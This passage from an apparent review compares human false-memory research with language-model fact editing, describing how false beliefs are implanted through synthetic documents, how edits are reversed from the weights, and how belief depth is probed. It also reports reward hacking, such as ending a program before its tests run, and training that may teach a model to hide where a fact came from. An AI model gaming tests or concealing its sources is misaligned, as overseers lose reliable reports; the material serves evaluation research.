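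Their other objection was that a memory may become a mixture of the two versions. In one of Loftus's earlier studies, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When they chose from a wheel of 30 colours, some picked a bluish green. A test that offers only green and some unrelated colour would miss this. These people may have remembered both colours and deliberately chosen a compromise, though Loftus and her co-authors doubted it because people held so firmly to their answers.

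Payne and colleagues then combined 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 were significant individually, but overall accuracy was 75.8 per cent without misinformation and 71.7 per cent with it, a statistically significant difference. By the formula above, the share of people who could choose from memory fell from about 52 per cent to 43 per cent. The effect was larger in experiments where people without misinformation scored higher, as expected, since people who barely remember a detail have little memory of it to lose. Payne and colleagues also warned that researchers may have left opposite results unpublished.

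A lower score on the modified test still doesn't show that the old memory has gone. Carla Chandler used the test with photographs of nature scenes, showing people similar scenes between the originals and the test. In her 1991 experiments, accuracy on an early test averaged about 82 per cent without the similar scenes and 74 per cent with them. When the test came at least a day later, the averages were 79 and 78 per cent. Windschitl (1996) reports Chandler's argument that altered or erased memories can't explain this recovery, since an erased memory can't come back. Robert Belli and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 1992, with a loss of 8 to 10 points after a long delay and none after a short one. However, people in the short-delay condition had seen each slide for only 0.3 seconds, against 5 seconds in the long-delay condition, so the delay may not explain the difference.

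Later researchers tried to distinguish between the explanations by reversing the order of events. If the two versions are separate memories that compete, the wrong one should impair memory of the right one whether it comes before or after it. If the later version rewrites the earlier one, the wrong version should impair memory only when it comes second. Cybenko (2011), in *Interference in a Modified Recognition Task*, repeated Chandler's test and found strong interference from later material but no evidence of it from earlier material, which supports the rewriting explanation.

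Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, reached a similar result with a car accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. They found the usual misinformation effect, a smaller effect when people bet points on four options, and no effect when the misleading account came before the film. They favour two explanations, that the later version replaces the earlier one or that it blocks access to it, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them. They also caution that the change of order could itself have caused the result.

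*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 people. It finds a substantial average effect (0.735 standard deviations), but the results vary so much that its authors suggest treating the effect as a group of related phenomena. Warning people after they had received the misinformation reduced the effect. A warning can't restore an erased memory, so at least some misled people must have either kept the original memory or been ready to doubt an answer they had only adopted from the misinformation.

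The human evidence therefore gives good reason to expect an old fact to often survive a new one, but we can't tell from it how often. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar thought we might never know, since nobody can rule out that a memory is intact but the person can't reach it. Researchers who study models can go further, because they can examine and alter the weights.

### Recognising an answer the model no longer gives

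People can often recognise something they can't recall. Someone who can't produce a former colleague's name may still pick it out of a list, because they only have to judge the names in front of them rather than come up with one. The modified test therefore uses recognition.

Language models show a similar difference. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared how well models generate a fact ("What is the capital of France?") with how well they verify it ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). They suggest that verifying is easier partly because the model chooses between a few words, such as "true" and "false", whereas generating requires it to build an open answer from its whole vocabulary.

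To control what the models had learned, the researchers invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten versions of each fact and finetuned eight open models on them. The models ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. The training text contained only statements, so the questions were new to the models.

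Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. A model that can no longer give an answer may therefore still recognise it, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils recalled more words when given a better cue.

Davidson and colleagues then took models that had learned the original answer, rewrote every training sentence with a new answer, and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked separately whether each answer was true, they answered yes to both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They explain that the new sentences assert the new answer without denying the old one.

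This is close to the coexistence that psychologists proposed, and a test with only open questions would have missed it. The result comes from ordinary finetuning on short statements, which is more like synthetic document finetuning than like ROME. But synthetic documents are longer and may describe the new fact in a way that rules out the old one, so the result may not fully apply to them.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same state in two families of commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song held a given rank in a given week. In some questions the song was wrong. Some of these wrong songs had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later, and others were chosen at random from the top ten. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often than the random ones, especially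 when the songs were from one week away.

This fits with old answers surviving an update, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to accept a song from a later week as one from an earlier week, and a later song can't be left over from before the update. Confusion between neighbouring dates would explain that result equally well. GPT 5.4, however, was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks.

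The random songs control for a general tendency to say yes, as the unrelated words did in the word-list task. This tendency varies between models and settings. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller commercial models kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones. Allowing the OpenAI models more reasoning made them more likely to accept both true and false statements. Anyone comparing an edited model with its original should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both and include at least one wrong answer unrelated to the edit.

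An update that states the change openly might produce a different pattern. In the experiments reported in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, people who noticed that a detail had changed, and remembered the change, recognised the original better than usual. If documents explain that the Eiffel Tower moved from Paris to Rome, a model that still recognises Paris may have learned the history correctly. The tester then needs to ask where the Tower is now and where it used to be. (Whether a model keeps track of such labels is a separate check.)

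### Recovering the old answer from the weights

Locate-and-edit methods change far fewer weights than finetuning, so the old fact has more places to survive. Holmov and colleagues tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing which fact each one had changed. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks each weight in an edited matrix to be kept (one) or removed (zero).

The researchers trained one mask for each pairing of an editing method (ROME or MEMIT) with a model (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 7B). They trained each mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while limiting how many weights it could remove and how far it could change the model's other predictions. They then applied each mask to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on.

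Before masking, the edited models ranked the original answer above its replacement in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. With the mask, they did so in 68 to 82 per cent of the new cases, although the mask removed only 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in the edited layer. On the stricter test of whether the original model's top answer became the top answer again, it did in 60 to 78 per cent of cases.

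The mask probably didn't supply most of the old facts itself. It can only delete weights, and the 1,700 new edits concerned 1,697 different subjects, so it can't have contained an answer for each. But the training and test edits covered the same ten kinds of relation, so the mask may have learned something more general, such as favouring common answers to each kind, which would get some of them right. The share of reversed edits therefore isn't an exact measure of how many facts survived.

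Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edits work. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit added a signal at the edited layer about 35 times as strong as usual. Attention in later layers then drew heavily on this signal, and the model produced the new answer. The later feed-forward networks still processed the original fact much as before. The mask removed most of the extra attention. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 87 per cent, whereas the unedited model had given the true answers only 4.5 per cent. In Llama 3.2 the pattern was similar, but the gap between these probabilities was much smaller.

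To test whether edits need this extra attention, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Most of these edits therefore depended on the weights the mask removes, though more than a third succeeded without them. Holmov and colleagues think suppression also explains why edits so often fail to change related facts. They didn't test AlphaEdit, which adds its update under different constraints.

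If an edit overrides the old fact without removing it, a prompt that strengthens the old fact or weakens the new signal should bring the old answer back. Xie and colleagues found such cases in 2025 and called them "superficial editing". According to Holmov and colleagues, models that had passed the usual tests returned to their original answers when given adversarial prompts, which are designed to make the edit fail. Xie and colleagues traced this partly to information at the subject's last token in earlier layers and partly to particular attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in later ones. A routine paraphrase test can miss this weakness because its writer is trying to preserve the question's meaning, not bring out the old answer.

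Other researchers have reversed edits using only the edited model. Any matrix of a model's weights can be split into a sum of simple parts, each a column times a row, and these parts can be ranked by size. In 2026, Youssef and colleagues found that edits are concentrated in the largest parts, and that deleting these moves the model back towards its original answers. This reverses every edit at once, including those the model's owner wants to keep.

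Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed some edits and kept the others. They learned how much to shrink each number within the largest parts of a matrix, instead of deleting those parts. They gave the method a list of edited facts to reverse, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but not the original answers. Their guide was the edited model's own output with the largest parts deleted, and they penalized changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject.

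In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, deleting the largest parts entirely left a model that agreed with the edited version on only 21 per cent of the edits meant to stay. With the selective method, it agreed on 74 per cent, so about a quarter of the wanted edits still changed. Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and concluded that edits can be separated as long as there aren't too many.

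The ability to reverse edits helps people repair a model after a malicious edit. It also means that a developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on a locate-and-edit method to prevent others from recovering the old answer.

### Running the modified test on a model

Masks and reversal methods require access to the weights and a good deal of work. The modified test is a simpler first check. The design below adapts McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiment, and its details would need testing on edits whose outcome is already known.

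For the Eiffel Tower edit, Paris is the original answer, Rome is the suggestion, and the new item can be any city the edit didn't mention, such as Madrid. The usual efficacy score compares Rome with Paris, like the standard test for eyewitnesses. The modified test leaves out Rome and compares Paris with Madrid.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to offer a choice. The tester can give the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and read off the probability of each city. Suppose the unedited model gives Paris 90 per cent and Madrid 0.45 per cent, so that Paris is 200 times as probable. An edit that only makes Rome very probable might lower Paris to 2 per cent and Madrid to 0.01 per cent. The edit passes the efficacy test easily, but Paris is still 200 times as probable as Madrid.

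That ratio needs a baseline, because Paris is a famous city and a model may prefer it to Madrid for almost any tower. The ideal comparison is a model that never knew the fact but has received the same edit. No useful language model is ignorant of the Eiffel Tower, so the tester has to build the comparison in one of two ways:

- Invent a tower, give the same model an edit that puts it in Rome, and measure its preference between Paris and Madrid. This shows how much of the preference comes from the cities themselves and from the edit to Rome.
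- Take two copies of a model and teach only one of them that the invented tower is in Paris. Then edit both copies to say Rome. The copies now differ in whether there was an old fact to lose, so this is the better way to judge an editing method in general.

For a recent fact, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, an older model trained before the appointment may also serve.

With all three models, the tester can place the edited one on a scale. Let s be the logarithm of the probability of Paris divided by the probability of Madrid. Then:

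survival = (s for the edited model − s for the model that never knew) / (s for the unedited model − s for the model that never knew)

Suppose Paris is 200 times as probable as Madrid in the unedited model, 20 times in the edited model and twice in the baseline model, which was never trained on the fact. The edited model's ratio is 10 times the baseline and the unedited model's is 100 times the baseline, so survival is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. For this prompt, the edit removed half of the model's original preference for Paris relative to the baseline, on a logarithmic scale, but that doesn't mean half the fact remains.

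A score near 1 means that the old fact still affects the model's predictions as strongly as before, and the edit has only masked it with another answer. A developer correcting an outdated fact might accept this, but should expect the model to answer "Paris" again on some prompts.

A score between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret because the edit may have weakened the old fact for every wording, or removed it for some wordings and left it intact for others. The tester should therefore check each prompt's score before averaging.

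A score near 0 means that the old fact no longer shows up under this cue. The fact may be gone, or the edit may be suppressing it too well for the test to detect. ROME's search for a value that makes Rome probable can lower the probability of Paris in particular, since Paris is the main competing answer. Holmov and colleagues' results show that a model can almost always favor the new answer while its weights still allow the old one to return. The next step would be to try other cues, then a mask or reversal method, and finally retraining, which is covered in its own section.

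A score below 0 means the model avoids Paris more than a model that never knew the fact would. This is evidence that something about the old fact remains, because not knowing the fact would not make a model avoid one particular city. Negative scores are most likely after unlearning that trains directly against the old answer.

The test is uninformative if the unedited model and the model that never learned the fact score about the same, because there was no knowledge to lose. Payne and colleagues found this problem in experiments where people barely remembered the original information.

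The human experiments suggest further precautions. The tester should use several new cities, because Madrid may be unusually close to Paris or Rome in the model. For an edit to a number, the options should include values between the old and new ones, in case the model blends them as people blended green and blue. If the edit changed the Tower's height from 330 metres to 500, the tester could check whether 400 has become more probable. The tester should also include prompts that hint at the old answer, perhaps by mentioning the Seine, and add the same hint to the prompts about the invented tower. Otherwise the tester may mistake a clue in the prompt for knowledge in the weights.

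Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. The tester can then ask yes-or-no questions about Rome, Paris and Madrid, each in a new conversation, and compare the pattern with the unedited model's:

| The edited model says yes to | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rome only | The old fact doesn't show up on this test |
| Rome and Paris | The old fact survives beside the new one |
| Rome, Paris and Madrid | The model tends to say yes, so the test is uninformative |
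| Paris only | The edit changed open answers but not recognition |

Asking the model to choose between Paris and Madrid also works, with the order of the cities reversed half the time. A well-edited model may answer that the Tower is in Rome instead. The tester should record that answer and then ask which of the two cities would be the better answer if Rome were ruled out.

It also helps to run the test on a case where the old fact certainly survives, such as an edit made only in the prompt. Any sign that Paris has disappeared must then come from the test or from the model's willingness to go along with the prompt. Memory experiments had the same problem with people who remembered the hammer but deferred to the experimenter. If the survival score is well below 1 here, a low score after a real edit isn't evidence that the old fact was lost.

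How much it matters that the old fact survives depends on the purpose of the edit. A trace of a monument's old location may cause an occasional error. But a trace of a private address could be a leak even if the model never writes the address out, because anyone with a short list of possible addresses could run the same comparison and see which one the model gives the highest probability.

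## Testing whether the model believes the new fact or only repeats it

An edited model may learn to repeat a new fact without learning to use it. For example, it may answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but send a visitor to Paris to see it when planning a trip. Similarly, when people in a false-memory study agree that an invented event happened to them, the researchers have to work out whether they seem to remember it, believe it without remembering it, or are only being polite.

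### Lost in the mall

*Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known implantation experiment, which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. Relatives of 24 people supplied three true stories from each person's childhood, and the researchers added an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. The participants thought all four came from their relative. They wrote down what they remembered of each event and then discussed it in two interviews. Six of the 24 reported a full or partial memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that implanting a memory of a whole event is possible, not as an estimate of how often it works.

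The false memories usually took time to form. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* summarises an experiment in which Ira Hyman and colleagues told 51 students about invented events, such as spilling a punch bowl on a bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview, but 17.6 per cent did in the second and 25.4 per cent in the third.

Studies of false memory defined it differently, so nobody could simply average their results. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) recoded the transcripts of all 423 reports by the same rules. To count as a false memory, a report had to accept the event, add details that the researchers had not suggested, and describe some mental imagery. By this standard, 30.4 per cent of people had formed one. Another 23 per cent accepted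 to some degree that the event had happened but did not seem to remember it, and 10.4 per cent described vivid images but said they had no memory of it.

Scoboria and colleagues deliberately left the words "I remember" out of their definition because people may say them to satisfy the experimenter, just as a suspect may confess without believing they are guilty. For much the same reason, a model's one-word answer to a direct question is weak evidence that it believes the new fact.

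People also formed false memories more often when researchers included personal details, had them imagine the event and did not show them a doctored photograph of it (46.1 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent under other conditions). Researchers had not randomly assigned people to these conditions, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

Murphy and colleagues repeated the mall experiment in Ireland with 123 people, after publishing their design and analysis plans. They excluded 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have got lost as children. Independent coders found false memories in 15 per cent of people at the written stage, 19 per cent at the first interview and 35 per cent at the second. At the second interview, 10 people had full false memories and 33 had partial ones.

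The participants' own answers were quite different. At the end, 14 per cent of all participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 52 per cent said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85 per cent correctly identified it, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### The dispute over what to count

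In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin (2024) looked for six core details of the invented story in the transcripts of the people whom Murphy's team had judged to have false memories. On average, these people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Twenty per cent of those with supposedly full memories and 58 per cent of those with partial memories did not recall being lost at all. About half described something that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop.

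*Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) reports that the false-memory rate fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent when Andrews and Brewin excluded possible true experiences, required a minimum of core details and considered what people said about their own memories.

*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply to this analysis, argues that we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones, because human memory is reconstructive. This answers one part of the objection well. If people build every memory partly from general knowledge and other experiences, a rule that excludes borrowed material will exclude many convincing false memories. The argument is a weaker answer to the finding that many people did not recall being lost, since that was the event the researchers were trying to implant.

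Szojka and colleagues also note that the coders in both analyses often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was as low as 0.60 in Murphy's study and 0.49 in the reanalysis. Neither 35 nor 4 per cent is a firm figure. When people or models grade an edited model's answers, the results will probably depend on the grading rules in a similar way.

The dispute is much more about memory than about belief. Two-thirds of Murphy's participants said they remembered the event or believed it had happened. Scoboria and colleagues had belief ratings for 116 people, half of whom rated their belief above the middle of the scale. These ratings were about the same whether or not the person seemed to have a memory. It is normal to believe something about one's past without remembering it, as everyone does about their own birth.

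Belief may also affect what people do more than memory does. Scoboria and colleagues report that when studies suggested false childhood experiences with food, people who believed the suggestion changed their behaviour, and seeming to remember the event as well made no further difference. Scoboria and Mazzoni had already objected, in *Invited commentary on Brewin and Andrews (2016)*, that a focus on "full memories" gives too little weight to this influence of belief.

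Models have no episodic memory, so only the findings about belief are useful for judging an edit. Those findings suggest testing how a model uses the new fact as well as how it answers questions about it.

Implanted memories can also be undone. In 2021, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues implanted plausible childhood events, using either mild or heavy suggestion, and then tried to reverse them. According to *Unringing the bell*, they first reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's description instead of their own recollection, and then explained that memory is reconstructive. Both steps gave people general information about memory, which they could use to reconsider where their own memories had come from. Without episodic memory, a model could do less with the same information.

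### Learning false facts from stories

Someone who picks up a false fact by reading is a closer human match to an edited model. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories that contained errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people gave some of these errors as answers even though they had known the truth.

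*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that people who read the stories more slowly learned more of the errors in them. Readers learned fewer errors when they had to mark whether each sentence contained one. The researchers concluded that people accept what they read in a story passively and need constant reminders to check it. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports that reading the correct answers shortly before the story protected people from learning its errors, but recalling the answers from memory did not.

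Prior knowledge still counts for something. In an experiment reported in *Memory and truth*, people answered factual questions, received true or false feedback and then took a final test. *Memory and truth* gives these results for the final test:

| First answer | Feedback | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 99 per cent |
| Right | False | 69 per cent |
| Wrong | True | 56 per cent |
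| Wrong | False | 2 per cent |

False feedback therefore damaged correct knowledge somewhat but did not come close to erasing it. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that errors like these are side effects of processes that normally help people gain accurate knowledge.

Synthetic document finetuning resembles these stories because it presents a false claim as part of an ordinary text. Training also has no separate step that checks each sentence against the model's existing knowledge. The human findings suggest that a model can learn a false fact this way even when it has the right answer, but that well-established knowledge will be harder to change. Neither finding shows whether the model will use the new fact.

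### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues designed tests of belief depth to distinguish a model that believes a new fact from one that only repeats it. Belief depth has three parts: whether the model uses the fact in other tasks (generality), whether it maintains the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for its genuine knowledge (internal representation).

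They chose 24 false facts and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, by prompting, by AlphaEdit and by SDF. The facts came in four grades of plausibility. (The cutoff is the date when the model's training data end.)

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training data but no basic knowledge |
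| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is wrong on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The tests of generality check for the fact only indirectly, through tasks related to it. For the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model writes code for a smart oven in one test and answers a question about safety rules for hot equipment in a commercial bakery in another. In a third, it makes a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from everyday assumptions) of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then judges whether each answer fits the false fact or the true one.

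Prompted models and SDF models both used the implanted facts widely, though egregious facts affected practical tasks less. One SDF model's false belief about gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without giving the model a coherent belief. Varied synthetic documents seem to matter for SDF, because training on paraphrases of a single description generalized less well.

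Some of the scores make the edits look more effective than they were. For events after the cutoff, the unedited model's answers already fitted the false version much of the time, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The false version, in which nothing happened, was the more likely guess. If an unedited model agrees with a claim 70 per cent of the time and an edited one agrees 90 per cent of the time, the edit has raised agreement by only 20 percentage points.

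Prompted models and SDF models responded differently when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that supported the implanted fact. In a third test, another model argued against the fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented background.

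Blatantly false claims were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A model can therefore pass one test of belief and fail another, so a tester can't rely on only one kind of test.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced its belief in those facts. In one answer, the model considered the common advice to bake at 350°F but still chose 450°F. Once it had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer.

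This resembles the finding that people who read slowly learned more errors, although the cause may be different. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does little to make models question deeply held beliefs.

### What probes can detect

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while its activations still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones.

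They trained their standard probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then gave it pairs of statements about the implanted fact, such as one giving the baking temperature as 450°F and another giving it as 350°F. An edit passed if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false. SDF usually passed, except on the most egregious facts. So did prompting, even though the prompted models had given up their beliefs when challenged. Passing a standard probe is therefore not enough to show that a belief is deep.

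The adversarial probe is a harder test because its training includes implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each topic had been held out once. The implanted true facts serve as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents, whether or not the model believed them.

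This linear probe correctly identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all the SDF facts about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events just before it, which it could not distinguish from things the model really knew. Slocum and colleagues interpret a high error rate on such a probe as evidence that the model genuinely believes the implanted facts.

A low error rate is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may distinguish implanted facts from others for reasons other than the model's disbelief. They found that one adversarial probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up on this tone. The probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model stores some implanted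 facts as suppositions, though the evidence is inconclusive.

### Facts that the prompt supplies

SDF takes a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact that appears in a special tag in its system prompt. For this method, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF, they generated documents about thousands of false facts and placed each document after a tag stating its fact. They tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

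The main measure, the belief rate, counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source. The unedited model often acted on a fact in the tag, but it nearly always said where the fact came from. Similarly, a person who says "my mother told me I got lost" has not claimed to remember getting lost.

On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9 per cent in the unedited model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets. The model also came close to ordinary SDF on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except on questions about events after the cutoff. It had no other knowledge of these events and tended to attribute them to the prompt.

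Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model whether it was sure and then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model stuck to the new fact more reliably with prompt-conditioned SDF than with plain prompting, but less reliably than with ordinary SDF.

They also read the model's activations with a tool called a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. The counts were high when the unedited model processed a false fact in the tag, and much lower for the trained model. Unlike the answers alone, this suggests the trained model was not internally treating the fact as false.

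Next, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a reward, to stop it from citing the tag. The model earned the reward only if it acted on the fact and kept the tag out of both its answer and its reasoning. Belief rates rose and matched those of ordinary SDF on some tests. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the tests harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more than before. The same problem arises whenever a developer adjusts an edit until it passes a test, so developers should keep some tests, and preferably some kinds of test, out of that process.

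### A belief that did not carry over

A model's belief can turn out to be shallow even if it passes tests the model never trained on. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A training prompt that describes hacking as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior, so we might expect that a model that already believes hacking is acceptable would avoid the misbehavior too.

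Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied that view in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after training on coding problems that rewarded hacking, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A prompt that called hacking acceptable still reduced the misalignment.

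SDF did influence later learning when it introduced a new association. In another experiment, the documents said that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences, a link the original model did not make. After the model trained on these documents learned to hack, it gave answers based on consequences more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they tested, can add an association more reliably than it can override one.

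The result shows that good answers can give the wrong idea of how a model will learn. But it comes from one model and one training environment, and the belief concerned what is acceptable, not a plain fact. The documents may also have done harm themselves by strengthening the link between hacking and misbehaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that a fact about a monument would fail in the same way.

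A tester could adapt this approach to the Eiffel Tower. After editing the model to place the Tower in Rome, the tester could train a copy of the model on a new statement, such as "the city with the Eiffel Tower will host the Vellan Games", and ask where these invented games will take place. Models may fail to combine facts this way even when both are true, so the tester should also try a statement about "the city with the Colosseum".

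### Plausibility in people and in models

Implausible claims are harder to implant in both people and models. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues reported in 1997 that none of their participants formed a false memory of receiving an enema as a child. Scoboria and colleagues note that a sibling, rather than a trained researcher, conducted those interviews, which may have contributed to the result. Pezdek later tested children on the enema and on getting lost in a mall. Szojka and colleagues report that the children who accepted either event were far more likely to accept getting lost than the enema.

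Implausible claims probably fail for different reasons in people and in models. Scoboria and colleagues argue that people don't search their memory for an event until they think it might have happened, so an implausible suggestion can fail before the search begins. Training changes a model's weights whether or not the claim is plausible. That may be why models can learn to state a blatantly false claim and use it in calculations, but reject it when they examine it, since it still contradicts their other knowledge.

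According to research that Scoboria and colleagues cite, people can also come to find an unlikely event more plausible, and may then form false memories of it. The long background description used in SDF could make a false fact more plausible to the model in a similar way, by explaining how it fits with everything else and leaving fewer contradictions.

Plausibility also makes results harder to interpret, because a belief that was already there can look like a successful implant. Some of Murphy's participants may really have got lost, and the unedited model would have guessed some of Slocum's false events.

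By Slocum's grades, the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is egregious. If that edit fails when the model is challenged, testers can infer little about an edit that names a company's new chief executive, which may not conflict with anything the model has learned. Testers should use facts as plausible as the ones they intend to edit and report the results for each grade separately.

### Testing the Eiffel Tower edit

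The steps below adapt these experiments to the Eiffel Tower. Their order runs from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Step | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" in several wordings | The unedited model |
| Indirect task | Plan a day out that starts at the Tower | The same task for the Colosseum and the Louvre |
| Challenge | Say that reliable sources disagree with the answer | The same challenge to a true fact |
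| Probe | Classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | Statements that the probe has not seen |

The tester should also run the first three steps on a copy of the model that has the new fact only in its system prompt. Slocum's results suggest that this copy will pass the direct questions and most indirect tasks but often abandon the fact when challenged. If it keeps affirming the fact, the challenge is probably too weak to distinguish a deep edit from a shallow one.

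If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, an indirect task should mention neither city, and its answer should depend on where the model places the tower. Asking about the local currency or time zone is useless, because the two cities share both. Asking how much fuel a small plane needs to fly from London to the tower works better, because Paris is about 340 kilometres away and Rome is more than 1,400.

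The tester should report unclear answers, as Slocum and colleagues did, instead of dropping them. Suppose 10 answers out of 100 fit Rome, 2 fit Paris and 88 fit neither. If the tester drops the unclear answers, the edit scores 83 per cent, although only 10 of the 100 answers used the new fact.

For the challenge, the tester can follow Sutradhar and Roger and push back twice, counting a success only if the model says "Rome" both before and after the pushback. Sutradhar and Roger also asked questions that assumed the true fact. For the Tower, one could be "Which bridge over the Seine has the best view of the Eiffel Tower?" A model that believes the edit should correct the question. Since chat models tend to agree with users, the tester also needs to know how often the same model gives up a true fact. If it abandons the Colosseum's location as readily as the Tower's, the problem is its general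 tendency to give in.

The tester can also adapt Murphy's final question by listing four statements, telling the model that one is an implanted falsehood, and asking it to pick that one out. The other three should be true but surprising, or the model may choose the statement about the Tower just because the location sounds odd. Over many edits, with the order shuffled, a model that can't tell the implanted falsehood from the true statements should pick it about a quarter of the time.

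Probes come last because they require access to the model's activations and their results are the hardest to interpret. If a standard probe still classifies "Paris" as true, the edit has probably changed the answer more than the belief. If it classifies "Rome" as true, the tester still needs the results of the challenge, since prompting can produce the same result. An adversarial probe requires many edits, including some that insert true facts, so it is better for judging an editing method than a single edit.

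A model that fails the direct question needs no further testing. If it passes that but fails the indirect tasks, it is probably repeating an answer, which was the usual problem with AlphaEdit. If it passes both but gives up the new fact when challenged, this suggests that it was going along with the claim. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern with prompting.

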